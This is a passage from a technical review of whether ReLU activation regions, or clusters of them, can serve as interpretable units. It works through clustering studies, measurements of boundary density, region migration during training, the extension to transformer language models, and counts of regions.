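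They also did not report how many clusters they examined, how many had one meaning, or how they judged this. Nobody rated the clusters without knowing where they came from. They used an untrained network when they measured boundary density, but not when they examined the clusters. This omission is important because random boundaries preserve angles well, and the untrained first layer in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment already showed some structure.

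Another unknown is how many inputs belonged to a cluster. HDBSCAN discards isolated points as noise, so the clusters it keeps are the easiest to label. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* applied the algorithm to the dictionary directions of SAEs. It classified over 90% of the directions as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and in GPT-2 small it assigned at most about 35% to a cluster. Activations may cluster differently, but if a similar share of them were noise, most inputs would belong to no cluster, even if most clusters had a single meaning.

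*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) offers a way to measure how often clusters of inputs match known features. It clusters tokens by their susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a language model respond to small changes in the data distribution. For each cluster, it then checks whether any SAE feature is active on at least 80% of a sample of the tokens. Of 510 clusters, 259 had a match, and most of the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens in random clusters. The same check, applied to groups of activation patterns instead, would show how often they coincide with a direction that researchers have already identified.

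Even a cluster with one clear label may not correspond to one feature. Sharkey told a reader that a small region means one thing "on one level of abstraction", but that this thing could be a combination of simpler features. For example, a cluster of duck photographs taken in sunshine could mean "ducks on sunny days" without providing a separate unit for either ducks or sunshine. Clustering gives each input only one label, so it cannot separate the two.

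### Clusters that depend on the sample

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) applied HDBSCAN more systematically to image classifiers. Their patterns are profiles of how strongly each neuron activates, rather than lists of on/off states. They divided each neuron's values by the largest absolute value it reached, so that neurons with a wide range would not dominate. For convolutional layers, they usually averaged each channel over all positions, so that a dog would count as the same thing at the top or bottom of an image. They then clustered the profiles with a minimum cluster size of five.

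In the first layer of a digit classifier, 1s that leaned left, leaned right and stood upright formed separate clusters. These are more interesting than a single cluster for each digit, since the labels do not distinguish between ways of writing a 1. In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, one cluster contained images of people holding fish. Almost all the ImageNet photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding the fish, so the network may have learned to recognise the setting instead of the animal. Other researchers had already noticed this problem, which gives the method some independent support.

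Bäuerle and colleagues also tested whether people agreed about the clusters. They removed the labels from a selection and asked eight machine-learning practitioners to give each cluster a short title. Agreement was high, but the study was small and informal, and the team had chosen which clusters to present. For the upright 1s, some people wrote "straight line" and others "straight one", which leaves open the important question of whether an early layer has picked out a stroke or a digit.

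The clusters also changed with the data, which is more troubling for treating them as basic units. Larger samples generally produced more clusters with finer distinctions, and a cluster of night-time images appeared in the training set but not in the test set. The clusters also depended on how the team summarised each channel. When they used its highest value, images with artificial white backgrounds shared a cluster with images that merely had bright areas. When they used the average and the spread, most of the images with white backgrounds had their own cluster.

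The network's weights fix the boundaries of individual regions. But Black and colleagues' proposed unit is a group of regions, and the weights alone don't determine where one group ends and the next begins. If a clustering algorithm forms the groups, they depend partly on the sample and the settings. Bäuerle and colleagues accept this for their purposes. They offer the clusters as a way to explore a layer, and state that these can neither provide a complete list of its concepts nor serve as a quantitative evaluation of a network.

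### Rules instead of clusters

One way to avoid clustering is to look for what all the patterns of a class have in common. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, do this with algebra that other researchers developed to study firing patterns in the brain. Their first example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The pattern consists of the two inputs and two neurons, one that is on when at least one input is 1 and one that is on when both are.

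| Inputs | XOR | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0000 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1010 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0110 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1111 |

Call the digits x₁ to x₄. Both patterns for which XOR is true satisfy these equations, and no other pattern does:

x₄ = 0
1 − x₃ = 0
1 − x₁ − x₂ = 0

(The arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.) The neural ideal of a class is the set of all polynomials that equal zero on every pattern in the class, and the expressions on the left generate it. They mean that the "both" neuron is off, the "either" neuron is on, and exactly one input is 1. Such a description applies to a whole set of patterns and shows precisely which neurons matter.

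Readable rules are much harder to get from a realistic network. Yerrapati and colleagues trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons. They report that images of the same digit tend to have similar patterns, but they give no figures and no comparison with an untrained network. To explain what the network had learned, they averaged the images that turned each neuron on and, separately, the images that left it off, which amounts to labelling single neurons.

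They also prove that an input belongs to a class exactly when its pattern satisfies all the class's equations. But they assume that inputs from different classes never share a pattern, and Zhang and Wu found regions that contained points from several classes. In practice, the equations also come from patterns in the training data. Eighty neurons allow about 10²⁴ patterns, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. He and colleagues found that nearly every digit image had its own pattern in the networks they studied. If that is also true here, an ordinary new 7 could have a pattern that no training image had, and so fail the equations for 7s.

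Units that constrain only some of the neurons would group inputs together even if their full patterns differed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines such units for SAEs. Each unit is the set of inputs that turn on every neuron in a chosen group, whatever the other neurons do. Different concepts can use groups of different sizes, so a unit can involve more than a single neuron without specifying the full pattern.

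*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) examines the on/off patterns of eight neurons in one layer of a language model. The neurons were chosen because their firing rates differ most between tokens that need a slight nonlinear correction and tokens that a linear map can handle. One pattern, with only one neuron on, was 41 times as common among the tokens that needed the correction as among the others. The tokens that needed the correction and had this pattern were function words such as "a", "and", "is" and "the".

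So short patterns can correspond to grammar, although the factor of 41 measures the link with nonlinearity, and the grammatical label comes from looking at the words. It is also unclear how much information the pattern adds beyond its one active neuron, which was on in 19 of the 20 patterns most strongly linked to the correction. How strongly the neurons were active gave further information about how much correction a token needed.

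## Whether region boundaries fall where meaning changes

Unlike clusters, region boundaries depend only on the network's weights. If boundaries are denser where meaning changes, researchers could treat the dense bands as the edges of groups and rely less on clustering. Black and colleagues predicted this pattern, and other researchers have measured where boundaries lie in several kinds of network.

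### Why boundaries might mark meaning

Black and colleagues give two reasons to expect region boundaries to fall where meaning changes. The first is that overlapping features interfere with each other. Suppose one feature points along (1, 0) and another along (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees apart. A later neuron that should respond only to the first feature can compute ReLU(x₁ − 0.6). At strength 1, the first feature gives a pre-activation of 0.4 and turns the neuron on, while the second gives −0.1 and leaves it off. The neuron's boundary, the line x₁ = 0.6, separates the two features. A network that stores many overlapping features should need many such boundaries.

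The second reason is that classifiers often have to separate classes that no flat boundary can divide. An affine map cannot help, because it stretches, rotates and shifts the data without bending it, but a ReLU can fold the data. For example, on the diagonal of the three-neuron network, where both inputs equal t, the output is above 0.5 only between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75. If these points form one class and the rest of the diagonal forms the other, no single cut along the diagonal can separate the classes, but a threshold of 0.5 on the output does.

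However, the fold in this example is at t = 0.5, in the middle of a class. A line from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9) crosses a boundary even though both endpoints are in the same class. A line from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4) joins two different classes without crossing any boundary. Folding therefore explains why a classifier needs boundaries but gives only a loose reason to expect them between classes, and interference gives a better one.

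### Boundary density in InceptionV1

Boundary density between two points is the Hamming distance between their activation patterns divided by the ordinary distance between the points. In the three-neuron network, the patterns for (0.2, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.8) differ in one digit and the points are 0.86 apart, so the density between them is about 1.16.

Black and colleagues first mapped the density of region boundaries on a flat slice through the 40,768-dimensional input space of inception5a, with a method adapted from *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018). The slice contained the activation vectors of three images. They computed the activation pattern at each point of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, counted the digits that changed between neighbouring points, and smoothed the result. Boundaries were densest between the three images. But they say the network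 has too many boundaries for such maps to show differences between classes.

Black and colleagues therefore measured the density of region boundaries directly between pairs of images. It was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes (Welch's t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). They call the difference small, and the tiny p-value means only that chance is a very unlikely explanation for it. The p-value is probably too low, because the test treats pairs as independent even when they share an image.

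In an untrained network, boundaries were no less dense within classes than between them. In the trained network they were less dense within classes, and the gap widened towards the output. Black and colleagues expected this, since early layers represent details that are only weakly related to an image's class. Two pictures of dogs may contain different lines and curves, but both contain fur, a face and a tail.

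Dividing by distance is necessary because images of different classes produce activations that are further apart, and a longer line crosses more boundaries even if the boundaries are unrelated to meaning. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) gives an example from untrained networks given measurements of breast tumours. Lines between a malignant and a benign tumour crossed about 71 boundaries on average, while lines between two malignant ones crossed about 46. A formula based on the positions of the endpoints and the network's starting settings predicted both numbers closely.

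In that formula, the number of crossings depends on both a line's length and how close it passes to the origin, but dividing by distance corrects only for length. If all boundaries pass through the origin at random angles, two vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart have a third of the boundaries between them and are 1 unit apart. At 90 degrees, they have half the boundaries between them and are 1.41 units apart. The density is 6% higher in the second case, even though the boundaries are random and don't reflect anything learned.

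Images of the same class probably have InceptionV1 activations that point in more similar directions, especially in later layers. Some of the gap, and some of its growth, could therefore come from geometry alone, even though the network's boundaries are not random. The untrained network does not rule this out. Black and colleagues noticed that its activations converged on the same output even for different inputs, so the angles between classes may have differed little.

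They also followed curved paths between the activations of two images, which don't pass closer to the origin as straight lines do. At each step, they estimated the local density from 150 random points nearby. In an early layer, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most often, but they describe the trend as relatively weak and the evidence as tentative. We would expect a weaker trend if geometry had inflated the straight-line result, although the two measurements also differ in other ways. When they averaged 200 such paths, density rose in the middle in lower layers but was flatter in later ones, which fits poorly with the idea that boundaries between classes become more concentrated towards the output.

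### The same lines before and after training

Özkan and Hirsch controlled for distance by counting crossings along the same lines before and after training. The lines joined inputs, which training does not move, so neither their length nor their position could explain a change in the count. Özkan and Hirsch also located every crossing exactly, so a neuron that turned on and then off again counted twice. Hamming distance would have missed both crossings.

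Their data covered 569 tumours, each described by 30 measurements. They trained small networks to tell malignant tumours from benign ones, using ten divisions of the data and five random starts for each. As a control, they also drew lines between random points unrelated to the data.

| Endpoints of the line | Change in crossings, two hidden layers | Change in crossings, three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
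| Two malignant tumours | −24.1% | −27.3% |
| Two benign tumours | −22.5% | −25.9% |
| One of each | +18.6% | +15.5% |
| Two random points | −4.3% | −9.2% |

For the lines between tumours, the direction of the change was the same in all 50 runs of each network. The effect also grew with depth. In the three-layer network, crossings between malignant tumours fell by 7.7% in the first layer and 48.5% in the third, while crossings between the classes rose by 7.6% and 30.5%.

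This is the clearest evidence that training places boundaries between classes, though it comes from a single small dataset. Novak and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits. They moved the input along ellipses that each passed through three training images. The input crossed fewer boundaries near the images than between them, and fewer when all three images showed the same digit.

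Novak and colleagues instead suggest that this happens because a blend of two 7s looks more like a real digit than a blend of a 7 and a 2. On this account, there are fewer boundaries near realistic inputs, whatever their class. The tumour experiment provides evidence against this as a full explanation. Its random lines were unrelated to the data, yet they crossed slightly fewer boundaries after training, so being away from the data was not enough for training to add boundaries.

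### How boundaries move during training

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked boundaries throughout training. To measure how many boundaries pass close to an image, they placed 50 points a short distance from it, two along each of 25 random perpendicular directions, and counted the neurons that were on for some of these points and off for others.

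In many networks the count fell at first, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and fell again much later. During the last phase it also fell around randomly chosen points, so the boundaries had to be gathering somewhere else. Exact maps of a digit classifier showed them concentrated near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Two squares near it contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Humayun and colleagues call this movement toward the decision boundary "region migration".

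They do not know why it happens so late. The timing might explain why Gamba and colleagues found that most paths around training images crossed more regions after training than before. If training stops soon after the network fits its data, there may still be many boundaries near the training images.

Migration coincided with greater resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs began to resist these attacks after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones. Black and colleagues had asked whether adversarial examples work by pushing an input across many boundaries. This timing fits that idea but does not show that a successful attack crosses more boundaries than a harmless change of the same size.

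Batch normalisation weakens or prevents migration. For each neuron, it subtracts the average μ of the weighted input w·v over a batch of data. Before any learned shift, the neuron's boundary is then the set of points where w·v = μ. The average squared distance from the data to this boundary is:

average of (w·v − μ)² / ‖w‖²

This is smallest when μ is the average of w·v, which is the value batch normalisation uses. Batch normalisation therefore pulls boundaries towards the data. When Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet with batch normalisation on ImageNet, the number of boundaries near test images kept rising, and the boundaries showed no sign of migrating. Black and colleagues used a version of InceptionV1 that, unlike the original, had batch normalisation. This may be one reason the difference they measured was so small.

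*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes lazy training, in which a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights and fits the data without significantly changing its regions. Only some training methods, therefore, make boundaries crowd together between classes, so this crowding is a less dependable guide to meaning.

Most of this evidence also concerns class labels. For regions to serve as units of interpretability, their boundaries would need to separate finer features, such as fur and feathers. A network's boundaries might cluster where its predicted class changes without separating the features that led to the prediction.

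### What happens when an activation is scaled

Black and colleagues' third prediction concerned how far researchers can scale an activation vector before its meaning changes. To test it, they scaled activations at inception3a, an earlier layer of the same network, and recorded the class scores and the local boundary density.

Black and colleagues describe a shell of dense boundaries around the origin in every direction they examined. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin, and vectors of Gaussian noise produced a peak too. Boundaries were sparse further out, yet the predicted class often changed there. Even their modest conclusion, that boundaries mark the inner limit of a direction's meaning, seems too strong, because if noise meets the same shell as a picture of a cougar, we can learn little from the shell about what either means.

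They are not sure why the shell exists. They suspect a link with the fact that most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. But a straight line from the origin covers the same length at every distance, so the extra volume does not by itself give it more boundaries to cross. What matters is where the neurons' thresholds lie. If a neuron in the next layer has incoming weights w and bias b, scaling a vector v by s switches the neuron at:

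s = −b / (w·v)

A peak at s = 0.5 means that many neurons have thresholds equal to about half the input they receive from the unscaled vector.

Random weights and biases do not produce such a peak. Özkan and Hirsch prove that, in a random network with one input, boundaries are densest at the origin. When the first layer's weights and biases all have a variance of 1, the share of its neurons that switch per unit of length at distance t is:

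1 / (π(1 + t²))

This is 0.32 at the origin, 0.16 at a distance of 1, and 0.03 at a distance of 3. Humayun and colleagues measured a similar decline in a random network with 18 layers. Boundaries can therefore be scarce far from the origin even without training, but the shell still needs an explanation.

Batch normalisation may be part of the explanation, because it moves boundaries towards the average activation. Suppose the average is (1, 0) and an image's activation is (1, 1). The point nearest the average on the line from the origin to (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is halfway along. Boundaries that pass through the average at random angles would cross the line most densely there. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a line from the origin to a noise vector unrelated to the average would cross most of these boundaries near the origin.

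The untrained network had no peak, but this may reflect only its starting biases. Networks often start training with every bias at zero, and if this one did, scaling a vector could not have crossed any boundary. The missing peak would then not show that learning creates the shell.

Black and colleagues have a better explanation for the class changes far from the origin. Even small transformations can move a large vector a long way, so the class can change without a boundary nearby, as it did along the diagonal of the three-neuron network. But this also means that boundaries cannot mark how far along a direction its meaning holds.

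Large activations can keep a vector away from boundaries in ordinary use too. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, studied massive activations, a handful of entries in a network's internal state that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The distance from a state x to a neuron's boundary is:

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

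If one entry of x is huge, x is far from the boundary of every neuron that gives that entry enough weight. For a neuron with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1, the point (0.6, 0.6) is 0.14 from the boundary, while (100, 0.6) is about 70 away.

Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest entries in trained networks to zero and counted the boundaries near the data. They also measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial attack.

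| Network | Entries set to zero | Nearby boundaries | Unchanged predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 47.6 | 39.8% | 71.9% |
| | Four largest | 62.0 | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| | Four at random | 47.2 | 38.8% | 71.7% |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 11.7 | 59.4% | 63.5% |
| | Four largest | 43.1 | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| | Four at random | 11.6 | 57.3% | 63.7% |

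The large entries clearly keep boundaries away, but this distance may not be what protects the predictions. Removing the entries also made the networks much less accurate, and a damaged network's predictions may be easier to change for other reasons.

Massive activations typically have the same value whatever the input, and act much like a bias. A state can therefore be far from any boundary because of a value unrelated to the input's meaning.

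### Boundaries of unequal importance

Like Hamming distance, boundary density counts every crossing equally. Gamba and colleagues showed that this can be misleading. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels scrambled. Fitting wrong labels requires a more irregular function, and in both classifiers the output bent more along at least 99% of the paths they measured. The number of regions rose along 78% to 100% of the paths in ResNet18, depending on how many labels were wrong, but along almost none in VGG8.

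Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Novak and colleagues examined 2,160 networks that had fitted their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, and found that the number of boundary crossings did not generally track how well the networks did on new images. The number of crossings depended heavily on how many neurons a network had. The sensitivity of the class probabilities to small changes in the input was a much better guide to performance on new images.

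Researchers who want to use boundaries as the edges of features would therefore need a weighted count like the one suggested earlier. They would also need to check that each change in the map matters for the feature in question.

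## Whether the approach carries over to language models

In a network built entirely from ReLU layers, all inputs that share an activation pattern go through the same affine map. Language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and update it in blocks. In each block, attention adds information from other tokens, and a layer of neurons, the MLP layer, adds its own output. Both read a normalised copy of the vector. Attention, the normalisation step and the neurons' smooth activation functions each break the exact link between a pattern and an affine map.

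### Neurons without a sharp threshold

GPT-2's neurons use GELU and those of many newer models use SiLU, the smooth functions introduced earlier, so these models have no exact regions. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, kept the idea of a pattern by replacing each digit with a probability. A ReLU neuron chooses between two affine maps, one that gives 0 and one that gives the pre-activation z. In the soft version, the neuron is on with probability p, and its output is a weighted average of the two maps:

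p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))
output = p × z + (1 − p) × 0 = pz

This is exactly SiLU. When z is 2, p is 0.88 and the output is 1.76, where a ReLU would give 2. When z is 0.1, p is 0.52, so the neuron is about half on. Replacing z with ηz in the exponent controls how sharp the switch is. At η = 0 the two maps always have equal weight, and as η grows the neuron approaches a ReLU. GELU is close to the function with η = 1.7.

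Far from the threshold, p is nearly 0 or 1, so rounding it changes little. Black and colleagues rounded it when they clustered GPT-2's activation patterns, and the sign experiments on vision models suggest that rounded patterns stay informative under smooth activation functions.

Small uncertainties about single neurons add up, though. Suppose each of the 3,072 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 small is in its likelier state with probability 99.9%. If the neurons are independent, the likeliest pattern for the whole layer has a probability of 0.999^3072, or about 5%. (Balestriero and Baraniuk prove independence only for neurons with perpendicular weights, and 3,072 neurons with a 768-dimensional input can't all have perpendicular weights.) An input therefore belongs partly to many regions. This is less of a problem for groups of regions than for single ones.

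Keeping the probabilities instead of rounding them has larger drawbacks. Each value of p corresponds to exactly one value of z, so a list of probabilities contains as much information as the pre-activations and no longer summarises them, and two inputs will almost never share the same list. The blended map also gives wrong outputs for nearby inputs, whereas the map for a ReLU region is exact throughout that region. With p held at 0.88, raising z from 2 to 3 would give an output of 2.64, but the true output is 2.86.

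Llama models add a further complication because their MLP layers use SwiGLU, which multiplies each SiLU output by a second weighted sum of the input. Even with a sharp threshold, a neuron that is on would output the product of two linear functions, which is not affine. For example, if the two factors are 2 and 3, doubling the input raises the product from 6 to 24, whereas a linear function would give 12.

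### Attention between tokens

Attention can change what a token receives even when no neuron switches. Suppose two earlier tokens hold the values 1 and 5, and attention weights them equally. The current token receives their average, 3. If a small change in one of the earlier tokens raises the second token's weight to three-quarters, the current token receives 4. This effect is not affine, because the weights depend on products of activations at different positions. Black and colleagues asked how to describe regions in this case but left the question open.

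The simplest reply is to study one MLP layer at a time. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) point out in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* that an MLP layer processes every token separately with the same weights. All tokens therefore share one set of regions, and attention only affects which region each token falls in. But studying layers separately gives up much of the appeal of patterns, since a pattern over several layers was supposed to identify both a set of inputs and how the network processes them. Some of Black and colleagues' GPT-2 clusters did use patterns from layers 9 to 11, but attention operates between those layers, so two tokens with the same pattern may still undergo different computations.

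Another reply is to keep the whole network and freeze everything nonlinear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, ran models on a text and fixed the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the neurons' gates at the values they took. This leaves a linear map from the input vectors to the output vector. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models at 32-bit precision, this map reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million. A few directions dominated each map, and some corresponded to relevant words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words included "most", the model's prediction, and words related to the Golden Gate Bridge.

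The accuracy of these maps is not evidence that language models have regions. Freezing the single neuron above at p = 0.88 also reproduces its output perfectly at z = 2, but gives the wrong output at z = 3. Golden acknowledges that each map holds only at the exact input, not near it, so it must be recomputed for every text. Such a map can help explain one prediction but cannot serve as a reusable unit.

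### LayerNorm and cone-shaped regions

When Neel Nanda argued that LayerNorm should favour directions over regions, Sharkey replied that a network can have both. If every boundary passes through the origin, all regions will extend outwards without limit and "essentially be directions". Sharkey added that the group had not thought much about LayerNorm, and wanted to know whether the effect was real and strong enough for researchers to ignore regions.

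Some widely used models fit the case Sharkey imagined. Balestriero and colleagues note that the MLP layers of models such as Llama 2 and Mistral have no biases, so their regions are cones and rescaling cannot move a vector out of one. (They also call the affine description exact for these models, which overlooks the second factor in SwiGLU.) The cone shape resolves Nanda's worry about rescaling, but each cone contains many directions. For example, three lines through the origin cut a plane into six wedges averaging 60 degrees, and vectors at opposite edges of a wedge could mean quite different things. Researchers would still have to choose whether to label the wedge or the directions inside it.

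LayerNorm may also remove less information about size than it seems to. Another reader in the same discussion suggested that some GPT-2 models preserve this information with one very large entry. For example, rescaling (3, 4, 100) to length 1 gives about (0.03, 0.04, 1). Doubling the first two entries before rescaling gives about (0.06, 0.08, 1), so a change in the features' strength is almost fully preserved and can still move the vector across a boundary. The massive activations described earlier could be such entries.

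Dividing by a vector's length is also nonlinear, a fact that *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post from Conjecture, describes as often overlooked. An MLP layer's output is therefore not an affine function of the residual stream, even while no neuron switches on or off.

### Region statistics and toxic text

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether information about regions is useful in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They computed seven numbers for each layer. Four describe how many neurons are on: the average over all tokens, and the minimum, maximum and spread among individual tokens. The other three are the minimum, average and spread of the tokens' distances to the nearest boundary. A 32-layer model therefore gives 224 numbers for each text.

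They then trained simple classifiers on these numbers to recognise toxic text. The toxic examples were online comments that people had labelled toxic and ordinary passages into which they had inserted a toxic sentence at a random point. The score was the chance that a classifier would rank a random toxic text above a random harmless one. With Llama 2 7B, a linear classifier scored 99.2%, while the best of six existing detectors scored 82.1%. A classifier that used only the first three layers scored 94.7%.

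These results provide little evidence about regions as units, because the averages don't record which neurons are active. Two tokens that activate entirely different neurons look the same if they activate the same number of neurons and are equally far from a boundary. The comparison also favors the method, because the existing detectors had not been trained on this mixture of texts and an inserted sentence may stand out by its style. A linear probe trained on the same model's activations would be a stronger baseline. Balestriero and colleagues expect their numbers to suit coarse tasks, such as detecting toxicity or the subject of a text.

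### Many switches and one change of output

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) compared regions more directly with a model's behaviour. They took the residual-stream vectors of two prompts after the first layer, moved from one vector to the other in small steps, and ran the rest of the model at each step. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They call the areas where the output stays nearly constant "stable regions". Between two prompts that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate.

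When the test was repeated with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights showed almost none. Results were similar in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

Janiak and colleagues then counted the neurons in the last layer whose signs differed between the two ends of the path. Hundreds or thousands typically did, although the output usually jumped only once. They concluded that a stable region contains many polytopes. This would strengthen the case for using groups of polytopes as units, because the model's own behaviour would determine where a group ends, rather than a clustering algorithm.

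However, the count compares only the two ends of the path, so it does not show where the neurons switched. If most of them switched during the jump, the flat stretches might contain few boundaries. That would instead support Black and colleagues' prediction that boundaries are dense where meaning changes. Counting switches at every step would show where they occurred.

It is also unclear how much stable regions reflect meaning. The last token was the same in pairs of prompts whose output changed smoothly but different in pairs with the steepest jumps. One smooth pair ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little besides "the". After a single layer, the vector at the last position may represent little more than the last token.

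### How nonlinear the MLP layers are

Telling a layer's regions apart would be of little use if their maps were all similar. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced each MLP layer, one at a time, with a single affine map fitted to it. The table gives the resulting increase in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Costliest layer to replace |
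|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (without its first layer) | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513% |

In many layers, one affine map does almost as well as the full set of regions, which supports the view that directions keep the same meaning in every region. But an MLP layer only adds to the residual stream, so a layer that contributes little can be replaced with little effect whether or not it is nearly linear. The average effect can also be small when the effect is large for a few tokens that depend heavily on the nonlinearity. Balogh found that replacement hardly affected most tokens but greatly affected a small share of them.

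Regions would be valuable if they could pick out the tokens that need an MLP's nonlinearity. Balogh sorted the vectors entering three of GPT-2 Medium's MLP layers into 20 clusters per layer, and no cluster cleanly separated tokens that needed the nonlinearity from tokens that did not. The token's identity did not help either, since its average need in one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no correlation (0.04) with its need in another. This is a reason for caution about the link that *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* drew between function words and nonlinear correction. However, the clusters were coarse and came from raw vectors reduced to 50 dimensions. Repeating the experiment with on/off patterns would test regions more directly.

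*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the slopes of whole transformer layers at different inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, a few directions dominate each layer's response, and their relative strengths are very similar across inputs. Different maps can have equal strengths. For example, a matrix that doubles only the first entry of a vector has the same strengths as one that doubles only the second. The paper therefore also examines whether the dominant directions line up across inputs.

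### Regions drawn from the data

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, defined regions by where a model's activations gather instead of by which neurons are on. They fitted up to 32,000 overlapping clouds to 100 million residual-stream vectors from a layer of Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions that capture most of the variation around it. The method describes a vector by its probability of belonging to each cloud and its position within that cloud. One cloud in Llama centred on the word "National", and its directions reflected the word's context. Another covered films, and its directions separated genres. Broader concepts, such as emotions, were spread over several neighbouring clouds.

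Shafran and colleagues steered models by moving their internal state partway towards a cloud's centre. In most settings this worked better than using SAE features, typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and for matching the intended concept. The clouds also did better than a strong supervised method on five of eight tests of locating a concept inside a model.

This is good evidence for local units, and it closely resembles Black and colleagues' proposal in having directions that apply within a neighbourhood. But the neighbourhoods depend on the sample and the chosen number of clouds, not on which neurons are on or off.

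*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) finds groups of neurons that tend to fire together in MLP layers. But it uses how strongly they fire, and each group is a weighted combination of neurons, so it is a direction. Barez and colleagues report that the underlying technique, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, has matched SAEs in small evaluations but that few large comparisons exist. Researchers could test activation patterns themselves by grouping tokens according to which neurons are on or off, then running the groups through the same steering tasks as the clouds and SAE features.

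## Whether there are too many regions to describe

On/off patterns divide even one layer of a small model into far more regions than anyone could list. Describing them might still be feasible if a model used only a few of them, or if many could share one description. Shafran and colleagues instead described a layer of a language model with at most 32,000 clouds, few enough for an automated system to label.

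### The count for one layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. When n hyperplanes are in general position in d dimensions, the number of regions is:

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. "General position" rules out coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines meeting at one point. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) takes this formula from a 1975 result by Zaslavsky, who also showed that arrangements not in general position give fewer regions. For the three-neuron network, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, which matches the table of its patterns. If its third line passed through the origin like the other two, there would be six.

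Adding the lines one at a time confirms the total. The first line makes two regions. The first line cuts the second into two pieces, and each piece splits a region in two, making four. The first two lines cut the third into three pieces, which split three regions, making seven.

If there are no more neurons than dimensions, all 2ⁿ patterns occur. With more neurons, some patterns become impossible, such as 001 in the example.

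An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that read a vector of 768 numbers. If the neurons had sharp thresholds and their boundaries were in general position, the layer would have C(3072,0) + … + C(3072,768) regions, or roughly 10^749. That is a tiny share of the 10^925 possible on/off patterns of 3,072 neurons, but still far too many to label. LayerNorm subtracts the average, which removes one of the 768 dimensions, but this only divides the count by about three.

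Black and colleagues say that the number of regions grows exponentially as neurons are added. In a single layer, this is true only until the number of neurons, n, reaches the number of dimensions, d. When n is much larger than d, the number of regions is close to nᵈ/d!, so doubling the neurons multiplies it by about 2ᵈ, which is still about 10^231 for 768 dimensions.

The formula is easy to use because it assumes general position. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove that without such an assumption, counting regions exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that with two or more, even approximating the count is hard. For large networks, researchers therefore rely on bounds or count the regions in a small slice of the input space.

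### How depth can add more

Montúfar and colleagues explain the effect of depth by comparing a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. If a layer maps several parts of its input space to the same place, any boundary a later layer creates there appears in each of those parts.

The three-neuron network folds its diagonal this way at t = 0.5. Two neurons are enough to make the same fold:

y = ReLU(2t) − ReLU(4t − 2)

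Applying the same formula to y folds the line again and gives four pieces, and a third layer gives eight. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in total, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,024 pieces. A single layer of 20 neurons can divide the whole line into at most 21 pieces.

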